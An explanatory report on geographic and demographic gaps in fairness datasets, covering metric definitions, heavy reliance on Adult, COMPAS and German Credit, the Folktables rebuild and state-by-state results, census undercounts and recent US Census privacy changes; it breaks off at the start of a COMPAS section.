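# Geographic and demographic gaps in fairness datasets, and the case for community-contributed data

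## What fairness datasets are and how they can leave people out

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies whether predictive models treat some groups of people worse than others, and what to do about it. Most of its experiments use records of past outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, earned a high income, or went back to jail. A fairness dataset is a dataset that researchers use to measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people. The most common kind is tabular data, which has rows and columns, usually with one row per person. Much of the field's evidence comes from a handful of these tables, most of them from the United States, so people who are missing from the tables tend to be missing from the findings too.

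A table of this kind has three types of column. Features are the inputs the model uses to make predictions, such as education, occupation or the number of earlier convictions. The target is what the model has to predict, nearly always reduced to two values. Protected attributes, which some papers call "sensitive attributes", are characteristics such as sex, race, religion or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. A column can belong to two types, and age is often both a feature and a protected attribute.

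This report often refers to three datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) documents all of them at length. UCI Adult, usually just called Adult, holds answers to a 1994 US government survey, and the target is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS shares its name with a risk-scoring tool that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the target is whether a defendant returns to jail for a new offence within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the target is whether they paid every instalment on time. All three have serious flaws, which later sections discuss.

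### Measuring a difference between groups

Suppose a lender's model decides on 150 loan applicants from two groups, and we know who would repay. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 16 |
| Would not repay | 40 | 30 |
| Would not repay, and the model approves | 8 | 3 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here it is 60% (60/100) for group A and 40% (20/50) for group B. It depends only on the data, so it would be the same under any model.

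Demographic parity holds when the same share of each group receives the positive prediction. The model approves 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 people in group A (56%) and 16 + 3 = 19 of the 50 in group B (38%). The demographic parity difference is therefore 18 percentage points, or 0.18. Some papers call this the statistical parity difference.

Equal opportunity requires that, among people who would repay, the model approves the same share in each group. This share, the true positive rate, is 48/60 = 80% in group A and 16/20 = 80% in group B, so the model satisfies equal opportunity.

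Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The false positive rate here is the share approved among those who would not repay. It is 8/40 = 20% for group A and 3/30 = 10% for group B, so the model does not satisfy equalized odds.

Published scores need some care because metric names are not used consistently. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the "equalized odds difference" that compares only true positive rates, which would give this model a perfect 0. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which comes to 0.05. Taking the larger gap gives 0.10. Researchers have not settled on one metric either. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed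 95 studies and found 26 that used average odds difference or a related metric, 25 that used demographic parity and 24 that used equal opportunity.

The metrics can also conflict, and the reason lies in the base rates. The share of a group that the model approves is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves

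(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates).

A model can meet both equalized odds and demographic parity only if the base rates are equal, or if it approves people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay, in which case it is useless. In the example, approving 6 of group B's 30 non-payers instead of 3 would satisfy equalized odds but leave a gap of (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.12 in approval rates.

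Base rates in real datasets differ by about this much. In the Adult dataset, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have a high income, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). A model with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes would meet equalized odds but have a demographic parity difference of 0.6 × 0.195, or about 0.12. This is above 0.1, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives as the usual limit for an acceptable difference.

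Small groups cause a separate problem. Group B has only 20 people who would repay, so a single decision moves its true positive rate by five percentage points. If it had only two, one decision would move the rate by fifty. When a dataset has more than two groups, the usual formulas compare the highest rate with the lowest, and the smallest group can easily have one of these by chance. Narla had a similar problem when testing a debiasing method (a technique that changes the data, the training or the decision thresholds to reduce differences between groups). The method failed to help in five of the 14 cases that started with a large disparity. Each of these five results reversed after one of two checks, a minimum group size or thresholds fitted on data held back from training.

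### Three gaps, and a fourth way to lose people

A geographic gap is a place whose people do not appear in the data, or appear too rarely to support conclusions about them. A bank in Nigeria, for instance, will find none of its customers in Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

A group gap occurs when a dataset records a group but includes too few of its members to support conclusions. COMPAS has categories for Asian and Native American defendants, but both are so small that they are barely visible in a chart of the dataset in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024).

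A dataset has an attribute gap when it does not record a protected attribute at all. Simson and colleagues examined 36 tabular datasets for a 2024 study, and none had a column for religion.

Researchers can also leave people out after collection, when they prepare the data. *FairSplit* (2026), for example, keeps only the African-American and Caucasian defendants in COMPAS. This is normal practice. Among 59 publications whose handling of race in COMPAS Simson and colleagues could reconstruct, 38 discarded some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data as it was. This is partly because, as *Where to Intervene?* (2026) notes, most fairness definitions and debiasing methods are formally stated or tested for two outcomes and two groups, so a researcher with six groups has to decide how to handle the other four.

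Datasets can also lose people, less visibly, through blank answers. Li and colleagues list 48,842 people in the Adult dataset, whereas d'Alosio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, list 45,222. The 7.4% difference fits the roughly 7% of rows that Fabris and colleagues found to have missing values, so the smaller file probably excludes anyone who left a question blank. If one group leaves more questions blank than another, dropping those rows also shrinks its share of the data.

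The four kinds of loss differ in how easily anyone would notice them. Removal is the easiest to undo because the original file still includes the people who were removed. An attribute gap prevents the calculation altogether. Without a religion column, for example, nobody can calculate a true positive rate for Muslims. A group gap allows the calculation but makes the result unreliable. A geographic gap is perhaps the most misleading, because the result may be reliable but describe a different population.

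### A good sample of the wrong population

The Adult dataset illustrates that last point. The US Census Bureau designed the underlying survey to represent the US population, and trained interviewers collected the answers. Whoever extracted Adult from it later filtered the records somewhat arbitrarily, but even without that filtering, the data would support general conclusions only about the US population at that date. A survey like this supports such conclusions because each member of the population had a known chance of selection. Someone living in Brazil had no chance of selection, and ten times as many American rows would make the American estimates more precise but add no information about Brazil.

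The formula above suggests that a debiasing method may not work the same way everywhere, even if its mathematics is general-purpose. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, base rates of 60% for group A and 40% for group B produce a gap of 12 points in favour of group A. In a country where the two groups repay equally often, there is no gap to correct, and where group B repays more often, the gap favours group B. The error rates would probably change too, since the connection between a person's occupation and the chance of repayment depends on the local economy.

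The available evidence on whether rankings of debiasing methods hold across countries is indirect. Simson and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and found that the ranking shifted considerably between combinations, with no consistent winner. The combinations differ in subject, size and period as well as country, so the result does not isolate the effect of geography. It does give reason to doubt that a ranking obtained on American survey data would hold elsewhere.

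### How few datasets the research uses

Fabris and colleagues found 226 datasets in 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from major conferences and specialist workshops between 2014 and June 2021. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only nine datasets appeared in ten or more articles, and over 100 appeared in only one article, partly because some of those were not public.

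That survey is now old, but the order it found has changed little. Simson and colleagues checked fairness papers from two 2023 conferences and counted 13 uses of Adult, 8 of COMPAS and 4 of German Credit. The only major newcomer was Folktables, a set of more recent tables that also come from US Census surveys, with 10 uses. Nepomuceno and Petrillo last updated the search for their mapping study of software fairness research in September 2025. They also found Adult, COMPAS and German Credit on top, but with German Credit now ahead of COMPAS.

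| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues: 558 articles, 2014 to June 2021 | Nepomuceno and Petrillo: 95 studies, search to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 37 (39%) |
| Bank Marketing (a Portuguese bank's sales calls) | 19 (3%) | 27 (28%) |

The higher percentages on the right are not evidence that concentration has grown, because the older survey covered work on text, images and other data, while software fairness research concentrates on tables. The dependence can be even heavier among researchers who specialize in tabular data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) found that 33 of 48 works on federated learning, which trains one model across many data holders without pooling their data, used Adult.

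Papers from 2026 still use these datasets. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tests language models on exactly these three tables, turning each row into a passage of text. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) includes German Credit and Adult among its five datasets. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* evaluates its audit of hiring software on Adult and COMPAS, neither of which contains a hiring decision. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses 120 tasks from a newer US Census survey, but for data beyond that survey it also uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, along with some hospital data. Such papers are easy to find if one looks for them, so these examples show only that the practice persists. The mapping study is better evidence of how common it is, together with Narla's remark in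 September 2026 that most studies still test on one dataset, often one of these three.

### Why the same datasets keep returning

Fabris and colleagues attribute the prominence of the three datasets to their use in influential early papers and, for COMPAS, to ProPublica's 2016 article on racial bias in the courts' risk scores. The datasets also suit fairness research because they come from real human affairs, record protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups, which gives a method something to correct. Using a well-known dataset also reassures reviewers that researchers didn't invent the data to suit their algorithm.

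Researchers then keep using these datasets largely because they need to compare results. A new debiasing method has to beat older ones, which have already been tested on the same data. d'Alosio and Moussa, for example, compare their method with 26 baselines on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. A researcher who chose an unfamiliar census table would have to rerun every rival method on it, and readers would have no familiar results to judge the numbers against.

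Software makes conforming even easier. The main toolkits for fairness research include very few datasets. Simson and colleagues (2025) counted eight in IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and six in Fairlearn. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) loads five datasets through AIF360 and describes them as needing no further cleaning. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses AIF360's versions for reproducibility, which is a good reason, since everyone then starts from the same file. But AIF360's standard preparation deletes every row with a missing value, so every study that uses it loses the same people.

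Researchers also choose fairness datasets because they are already popular. Simson and colleagues warned in 2024 of a "vicious cycle" in which reliance on standard datasets and attention to a narrow set of social groups reinforce each other. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether the data held about loan applicants matches how they describe themselves, starts from German Credit partly because Fabris and colleagues had ranked it third in use. The researchers had other reasons, chiefly its single real-world task and manageable number of features, and they argued that its age and oversampling of bad credits matter less for their question than for credit scoring. But Fabris and colleagues wrote the survey containing that ranking partly to question whether these datasets are suitable as general benchmarks.

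## UCI Adult and folktables: fairness data from United States surveys

Adult is the most used of the three tables, but for 25 years its documentation did not specify which survey it came from. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", although the US Census Bureau publishes several kinds of data and did not hold a census in 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found the original records, rebuilt the table from them, and released larger replacements called Folktables. Their experiments provide some of the most direct evidence of how fairness results vary by place, although they tested only places in the United States.

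### Rebuilding Adult

Each of Adult's 48,842 rows apparently describes one person, with 14 attributes besides the income target. The earliest fairness paper Ding and colleagues knew of that used Adult dates from 2009, and by 2021 they could find more than 300 such papers.

Their search began with the documentation of a closely related dataset that shares a creator with Adult, which led them to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that the Bureau uses for the official unemployment figures. They found that Adult came from the 1994 edition of the survey's Annual Social and Economic Supplement, which collects extra information once a year.

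The researchers had to identify the survey variable behind each Adult column, because Adult's documentation doesn't include the variable names. IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that redistributes census and survey records in a uniform format, lists more than 400 candidates for that year. For each column, the researchers searched for possible variables by keyword and worked out by hand how to translate the survey's codes into Adult's. They accepted a variable only if every Adult row exactly matched a person in the survey on that column and all the columns already settled.

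Thirteen of the 15 columns (the 14 attributes and the target) matched. Native country nearly matched, but did so fully only after the researchers recoded people from Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and they could not find out why this was necessary. The other column that did not match, "fnlwgt", is a survey weight that the Census Bureau calculates so that the sample represents the US population. A model trained on all 14 attributes therefore has an input that describes the sampling procedure rather than the person.

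The rebuilt table, IPUMS Adult, has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult. The difference probably arises because whoever made Adult used the survey weight to filter people, a step Ding and colleagues could not repeat. For their experiments, they used 32,094 people for training and 13,755 for testing. The total, 45,849, is 7.4% smaller than the full table. Adult shrinks by the same 7.4% when researchers delete incomplete rows, so Ding and colleagues probably deleted them too.

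### What the $50,000 threshold does

IPUMS Adult's main advantage is that it includes people's actual incomes, while Adult records only whether a person earned more than $50,000. This let Ding and colleagues check where that threshold falls in the income distribution. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile. Among Black people it was at the 88th percentile, and among women at the 89th.

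This has an odd effect on accuracy. Consider a rule that ignores every feature and predicts "no" for everyone. It would be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% of the time for Black people and 89% of the time for women. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest standard models, on Adult:

| | Always predicting "no" (approximate) | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
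| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

Models usually do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. This one has higher accuracy for Black people and women in the right-hand column, but that is weak evidence that it serves them especially well. It beats the blanket "no" by about nine points overall and by less than four points for either group. A model with high accuracy can also miss many high earners. A stronger model that Ding and colleagues trained on IPUMS Adult found only 46.5% of the Black people who earned more than $50,000.

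They then moved the threshold in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and retrained at each step. The base model was a gradient boosted decision tree, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They combined it with three debiasing methods. Learning fair representations (LFR) rewrites the data before training, ExpGrad changes the training itself, and a post-processing method sets a separate cut-off score for each group without changing the model.

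Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy far more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000, plausibly because few people in any group earn above the higher threshold, so a method has to change few predictions to equalize the groups' shares of positive predictions. When ExpGrad enforced demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the threshold rose. At the highest thresholds, there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods on equal opportunity.

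A paper that tests a debiasing method on Adult therefore measures how much accuracy the method loses at one rather extreme income threshold. The result may be correct but a poor guide for, say, an agency that decides who qualifies for help with rent, because the relevant threshold is likely to be much closer to the median.

### Folktables

Ding and colleagues built the replacements mainly from a different survey, the American Community Survey (ACS). US law requires people to answer it, which keeps response rates high. According to the Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*, the yearly sample is now about 3.54 million addresses in the United States and 36,000 in Puerto Rico, plus 158,680 people in group quarters, which include dormitories and shelters. The Bureau releases a subset of the responses as microdata (individual records without identifying detail), and the 2024 file covers about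 one percent of the population (Census Bureau, 2025). Folktables is a Python package that downloads these files and turns them into prediction tasks, five of which are predefined.

| Task | What the model predicts | Who is included | Rows, 2018 | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Workers over 16 with income of at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
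| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Young adults, 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Has a job | Ages 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

The insurance task leaves out people aged 65 and over because they qualify for Medicare, the federal programme for older people, and their answers would be too easy to predict. The mobility task keeps only young adults because over 90% of the general population stays at the same address from one year to the next. Even so, boosted trees are only two points better than always giving the same answer on that task, which makes it hard to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

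Each task covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. The District of Columbia is missing, though it has more residents than Wyoming. Every task includes age, race and sex. Users can also change the income threshold or define new tasks, which addresses the main complaint about Adult. The default threshold is still $50,000 so that ACSIncome can replace the older table, but it was less extreme by 2018, when about 37% of the people in the task earned more.

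### The same method in different states

Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on ACSIncome separately in each of the fifty states, applied each of the three debiasing methods for demographic parity between racial groups, and compared the results.

LFR reduced the disparity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Post-processing reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others. The researchers used the same code and questionnaire in every state, so the differences come from the people and the local economies, along with some sampling noise in the smallest states. A study that tested LFR in only one state could have found it useful or useless, depending on the state.

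*Retiring Adult* also trained a model in one state and tested it in the 49 others. Accuracy and the demographic parity difference both changed substantially, and either could rise or fall. A model post-processed to satisfy demographic parity in its original state often violated it in others. For example, cut-offs of 0.50 for White workers and 0.40 for Black workers might select 30% of each group in one state, which is exact parity. In another state with different industries, the same cut-offs might select 35% of White workers and 25% of Black workers, a gap of ten percentage points. Post-processing sets cut-offs for one distribution of scores, so it does not guarantee parity for another.

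Time mattered much less than geography. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity difference stayed nearly constant, with or without a debiasing method. They offered no firm explanation and listed the contrast between time and geography as an open question. The period included no recession, so the same stability may not hold across 2008 or 2020.

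### One rule for the country or one for each state

Anyone who wants to apply a debiasing method to a whole country has to decide where to apply it. One option is to train a single national model and correct it once, and the other is to train and correct a separate model in each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two on ACSIncome, with these results:

| | National model: accuracy | National model: parity difference | State models: accuracy | State models: parity difference |
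|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Post-processing | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The parity difference is the share of White people who receive the positive prediction minus the share of Black people who do, so it leaves out the other race categories. The state models were more accurate in every row, by 0.7 to 1.1 points. LFR looks weak in both versions. At the national level, it lowered accuracy by three points and the disparity by 1.1 points, while post-processing lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and removed nearly all of the disparity.

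Parity in every state does not guarantee national parity, because groups are distributed differently across states. Suppose a model approves 40% of both groups in state X and 20% of both groups in state Y, and that 60% of White people but only 30% of Black people live in X, while the rest live in Y. The national approval rate is then 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32% for White people and 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26% for Black people, a gap of six points. In the real data this effect was small, and the state models ended up only 0.6 points from national parity. A national rule has the reverse weakness, because its 0.3-point gap is an average and the gap within any one state could be much larger.

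State models can also give different answers to two people with identical records because they live in different states. Whether that is acceptable is a question of principle that the accuracy figures can't settle. Ding and colleagues noted that researchers had hardly recognised the need to make this choice, let alone advised on how to make it.

### Later tests across state lines

Testing across states has since become fairly common. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, trains on Arizona and tests on Massachusetts, then repeats this from Massachusetts to Michigan and from Michigan to Arizona. In each case, no data from the target state is available during training.

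*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reports a stricter test on ACSIncome. The researchers trained on 80,000 people from California, tuned their settings on three other states, and tested on 11 more, where between 68% and 95% of residents are White. Each method had to keep the difference in error rates between groups below a set limit. Ordinary training with a fairness constraint and post-processing both exceeded the limit in all 11 states. The paper's method, which aims for stability when the mix of groups changes, came closest to the limit and varied least from state to state. The same researchers designed the method and the test, so others need to confirm the method's success. The failure of the standard methods is easier to trust because it agrees with what Ding and colleagues saw in 2021.

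In another experiment, a model's fairness held up across states better than its accuracy did. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trains on the public insurance task in California and tests on eight states, with 5,000 people from each. Across 800 statistical tests, the paper's method showed a significant difference in true positive rates in 4.9%, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level. But its predictions were weak in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where public coverage among people on low incomes is much lower. The likely reason is that the model had learned California's eligibility rules. Unlike California, none of the three states had extended Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, to most poor adults. The fairness result was also easier to achieve than it looks, because coverage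 rates in this data hardly differ between groups.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) suggests another mechanism. It uses the 2018 data for all fifty states to measure how much a single feature, such as age, improves income predictions for each group, and finds that the balance between groups differs by state. In one case, age was about twice as informative for White workers as for non-White workers, which fits the idea that experience affects income differently across groups. A feature that improves predictions for only one group will produce unequal errors, and moving the model to a place with a different balance changes which group has more errors.

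Researchers do not always use the variation in their data. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds its 120 tasks from eight states, five prediction problems and three protected attributes, but mostly reports averages over them. Averages make models easier to rank, but they hide the differences that Ding and colleagues warned about.

All of this variation is within one country, with one federal legal system, one currency and one questionnaire. Differences between countries are probably larger, but these experiments can't show that. Testing an American model on another country's survey would often be impossible without changes, because the survey would lack some of the columns the model needs.

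### Why 32 times as much data did not close the gap

When a model makes more errors for one group, the usual advice is to collect more data, and more representative data. In one well-known success, researchers showed that commercial face recognition systems had high error rates for dark-skinned women, and IBM then retrained its system on more diverse images and reported a tenfold drop in error for that group.

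Ding and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens with income. They trained boosted trees on IPUMS Adult and on the 2018 ACSIncome data, which has 32 times as many people and is 24 years newer.

| | IPUMS Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
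| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model found more of the high earners in both groups, but the improvement was larger for White people, and so the gap widened.

The explanation is that the columns of a survey table do not fully determine a person's income. Two people of the same age, with the same education, occupation and hours, may earn $45,000 and $55,000, and adding more rows will not help a model tell them apart. Statisticians call the error that remains even for the best possible model the Bayes error, and for income it is well above zero. A photograph of a face, by contrast, nearly always contains enough information to identify the person, so with enough examples the error can fall towards zero for everyone, which also makes error rates nearly equal.

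An invented example shows how this leads to a gap. Suppose the columns divide people into those with strong records, 80% of whom earn above the line, and those with weak records, 20% of whom do. The best available model predicts "yes" for strong records and "no" for weak ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong records | 50 | 20 |
| Weak records | 50 | 80 |
| High earners | 40 + 10 = 50 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
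| High earners the model finds | 40 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% |

The model uses the exact odds for each type of record and treats the two groups identically, but the gap is still 30 points because half of group B's high earners have weak records, compared with a fifth of group A's. Adding a million more people from each group would not change the table. The general theorem behind this is that, if base rates differ, an imperfect model can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups. Calibrated means that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 70% have the outcome.

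The 1994 and 2018 figures are not directly comparable, however, because they come from different surveys and the nominal threshold stayed at $50,000 while incomes rose. The share of people above it went from about 24% to 37%, and Ding and colleagues had shown that disparities depend on where the threshold falls. The change from 11.5 to 14.8 points is therefore not a reliable measure of growing inequality. It is safer to conclude that the gap remained despite a very large increase in sample size.

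This suggests that the value of extra fairness data depends on what is added. Extra rows help when a group is so small that the model has learned its patterns badly or nobody can measure its error rates. They don't help much once the model is near the best performance the columns allow, and Ding and colleagues believe that well-tuned tree models are already close to that point on these tasks. If so, they argue, no debiasing method should beat simply adjusting the cut-offs, a conjecture they left for others to test. Extra columns could reduce the gap, for instance by distinguishing the high earners among people with weak records, but they may raise privacy problems. Rows from other countries can show whether the gap exists there.

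### Whom the surveys miss

Ding and colleagues called their work "entirely US-centric", a "notable if obvious limitation", and added that the field still lacked a richer set of international datasets. Folktables adds a great deal of geographic detail within the United States but, like Adult, does not cover other countries.

The gaps within the United States are smaller and harder to see, and one of them comes from the choice of columns. The race column in all five tasks has nine codes, from "White alone" to "Two or More Races". None of them is Hispanic, because the Census Bureau treats Hispanic origin as a separate question from race. The ACS asks that question, but the default tasks leave out the answer, so a researcher who uses them unchanged can't calculate an error rate for Hispanic people, roughly a fifth of the US population. Users can easily add the column through the package, but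 they first have to notice that it is missing.

To protect privacy, the Census Bureau gives each person's location in the microdata only by state and by areas of at least 100,000 people. As a result, most small towns and reservations can't be distinguished from the larger areas that contain them.

Other people are missing because they never appear in the Bureau's counts. The best evidence on who they are comes from checks on the 2020 census. The Bureau surveyed a separate sample of households, matched the people it found to the census records, and estimated how many people the census had missed or counted twice. The Census Bureau (2022) published the results as net errors, where a minus sign means an undercount:

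| Group | 2010 census | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | +0.01% | −0.24% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, living on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | +1.02% | +1.28% |
| Children aged 0 to 4 | −0.72% | −2.79% |

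The figures for the whole population and for Pacific Islanders are not statistically different from zero in either year. Among the changes in undercounts by race and origin, only the change for Hispanic people is statistically significant. The 2020 census also undercounted renters (−1.48%) and men aged 18 to 29 (−2.25%), and it slightly overcounted homeowners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* lists Black people, Hispanic people, residents of reservations, young children, renters and men under 50 among the groups the Bureau has persistently undercounted since 1990. The Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports significant undercounts in six states and overcounts in eight.

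The Bureau estimated that the 2020 census did not correctly count 18.8 million people. The total still came out almost right because duplicates and statistical guesses about unanswered households made up most of the difference. The survey used to check the census leaves out dormitories, nursing homes and the remote parts of Alaska, and it can miss the same people the census missed. Using birth, death and other records, the Bureau separately estimated that the census undercounted children under five by 5.4%, about twice the survey's figure.

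### What survey weights can repair

The ACS and the Current Population Survey are samples, so census errors reach them indirectly, through their weights. The Bureau sets these so that the weighted number of people in each group matches its official population estimates, which start from an earlier census and adjust for births, deaths and migration. The 2014 to 2018 files in Folktables are based on the 2010 census in this way, so the left-hand column of the table above applies to them. For the current decade, the Bureau starts from a blend of the 2020 count and other sources, which keeps out part of the 2020 error.

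Survey weights can correct for differences in response between groups. Suppose a town has 1,000 renters and 1,000 owners, and the survey reaches 8 renters and 12 owners. If every row counts once, renters make up 40% of the data. Giving each renter a weight of 125 (1,000/8) and each owner a weight of about 83 (1,000/12) restores the correct 50%. This works if the Bureau knows the true size of each group and the renters who answered resemble those who did not.

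If the official total for a group is 3% too low, every weight in the group is about 3% too low. This matters for counting people or distributing money, but it has little effect on fairness metrics. The true positive rate is the weighted number of high earners the model identifies divided by the weighted number of all high earners, so a factor that applies to everyone in the group cancels out. The same is true of the approval rate, and so of demographic parity.

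The more serious problem is that people who answer the survey may differ from those in the same group who don't. If the Hispanic renters who answer have steadier jobs than those who don't, a larger weight makes the steady jobs count for more, and the model's error rate for Hispanic people reflects the ones who were easy to reach. Weights can't correct this without outside information about the people who didn't answer. They also can't add information about small groups, since eight renters weighted to stand for 1,000 people still provide data on only eight, and a group with no rows can't be weighted at all.

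Much fairness research never faces these difficulties because the weights are easy to overlook. The Folktables documentation warns that users must account for them if the data is to represent the US population. But the default tasks use the weight only to filter out rows and don't pass it to the model, so an unweighted result describes the people in the file rather than the US population. Adult includes the weight, and many users have probably treated it as another fact about the person.

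### Changes to the surveys in 2025 and 2026

The ACS repeats every year, so its data should be easy to keep up to date, but it has become harder to follow since 2025, partly because the Bureau changed some of the questions. *Census Bureau Changes Health Insurance Question in 2025 American Community Survey* (2026) reports a new version of the insurance question, meant among other things to improve the measure of public coverage, which is the target of ACSPublicCoverage. If a model trained on 2018 data does worse on 2025 data, part of the decline may come from the new wording. The Bureau also listed educational attainment, a feature in all five tasks, among its new and modified content for 2025, according to *Census Bureau to Preview 2025 American Community Survey Content Changes in Webinar* (2026). More changes may follow in 2027, when the Bureau plans to let people in Puerto Rico answer online,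 as The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025) explains. A follow-up notice in May 2026 left out, without explanation, a proposal to revise the race and ethnicity questions in 2027.

A larger change concerns privacy. Combining enough columns of the microdata might identify a person, so the Bureau has long altered some values before release. Since June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) has forbidden this practice, which it calls noise infusion and defines as adding random values to the data. The Bureau may now protect people only by coarsening (publishing less detail, such as age ranges instead of ages) or, as a last resort, by withholding values.

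The ban affects the ACS because some of its protection depends on the forbidden methods. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports from a meeting with the Bureau's leaders that they count as noise both replacing sensitive ACS values with artificial ones generated from a statistical model and swapping values between records. *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) argues that such methods are often the only way to release ACS microdata. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups, and gives 2029 as the date for full compliance.

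The new policy has one advantage for fairness researchers: they can see when two categories have been merged, whereas noise can distort a small group's error rate without leaving any trace in the file. The 2018 data already has a visible example of withheld detail, a code in the ancestry column for answers that the Bureau withheld in certain areas. But if the Bureau combined the codes for American Indians and Alaska Natives, for instance, researchers could no longer use the data to measure error rates for each group separately. The Bureau has not announced which categories, if any, it will merge.

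So far the most obvious effect has been delay. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, protested in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce, which IPUMS also signed. The tables appeared on October 29 and were the first ACS release under the new policy, according to Census State Data Centers (2026). They cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, though a shorter set covers areas with at least 20,000. The Census Bureau (2026) says the five-year tables are due in January 2027.

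Tables of totals are no use for training a model, though, and IPUMS USA reports that the Bureau has not announced a date for the 2025 one-year microdata. A year earlier, the equivalent files came out on December 4. The order does not affect data the Bureau has already published, so the 2014 to 2018 files behind Folktables stay as they are. The newest one-year microdata available to fairness researchers covers 2024.

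## COMPAS: criminal-justice data from one Florida county

Unlike Adult and Folktables, which come from Census Bureau surveys designed to represent a whole country, the COMPAS dataset covers only people who received a risk score in Broward County, in southern Florida, in 2013 or 2014. Journalists at ProPublica collected the records to check whether the scores treated Black and White defendants differently. They chose Broward because it is a large jurisdiction that uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. Fabris and colleagues therefore call the dataset a convenience sample, one that contains whoever was easy to reach. It has still become a general test for fairness methods, and 69 of the 142 publications that Simson and colleagues examined in 2024 used it.

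### From 18,610 people to 6,172

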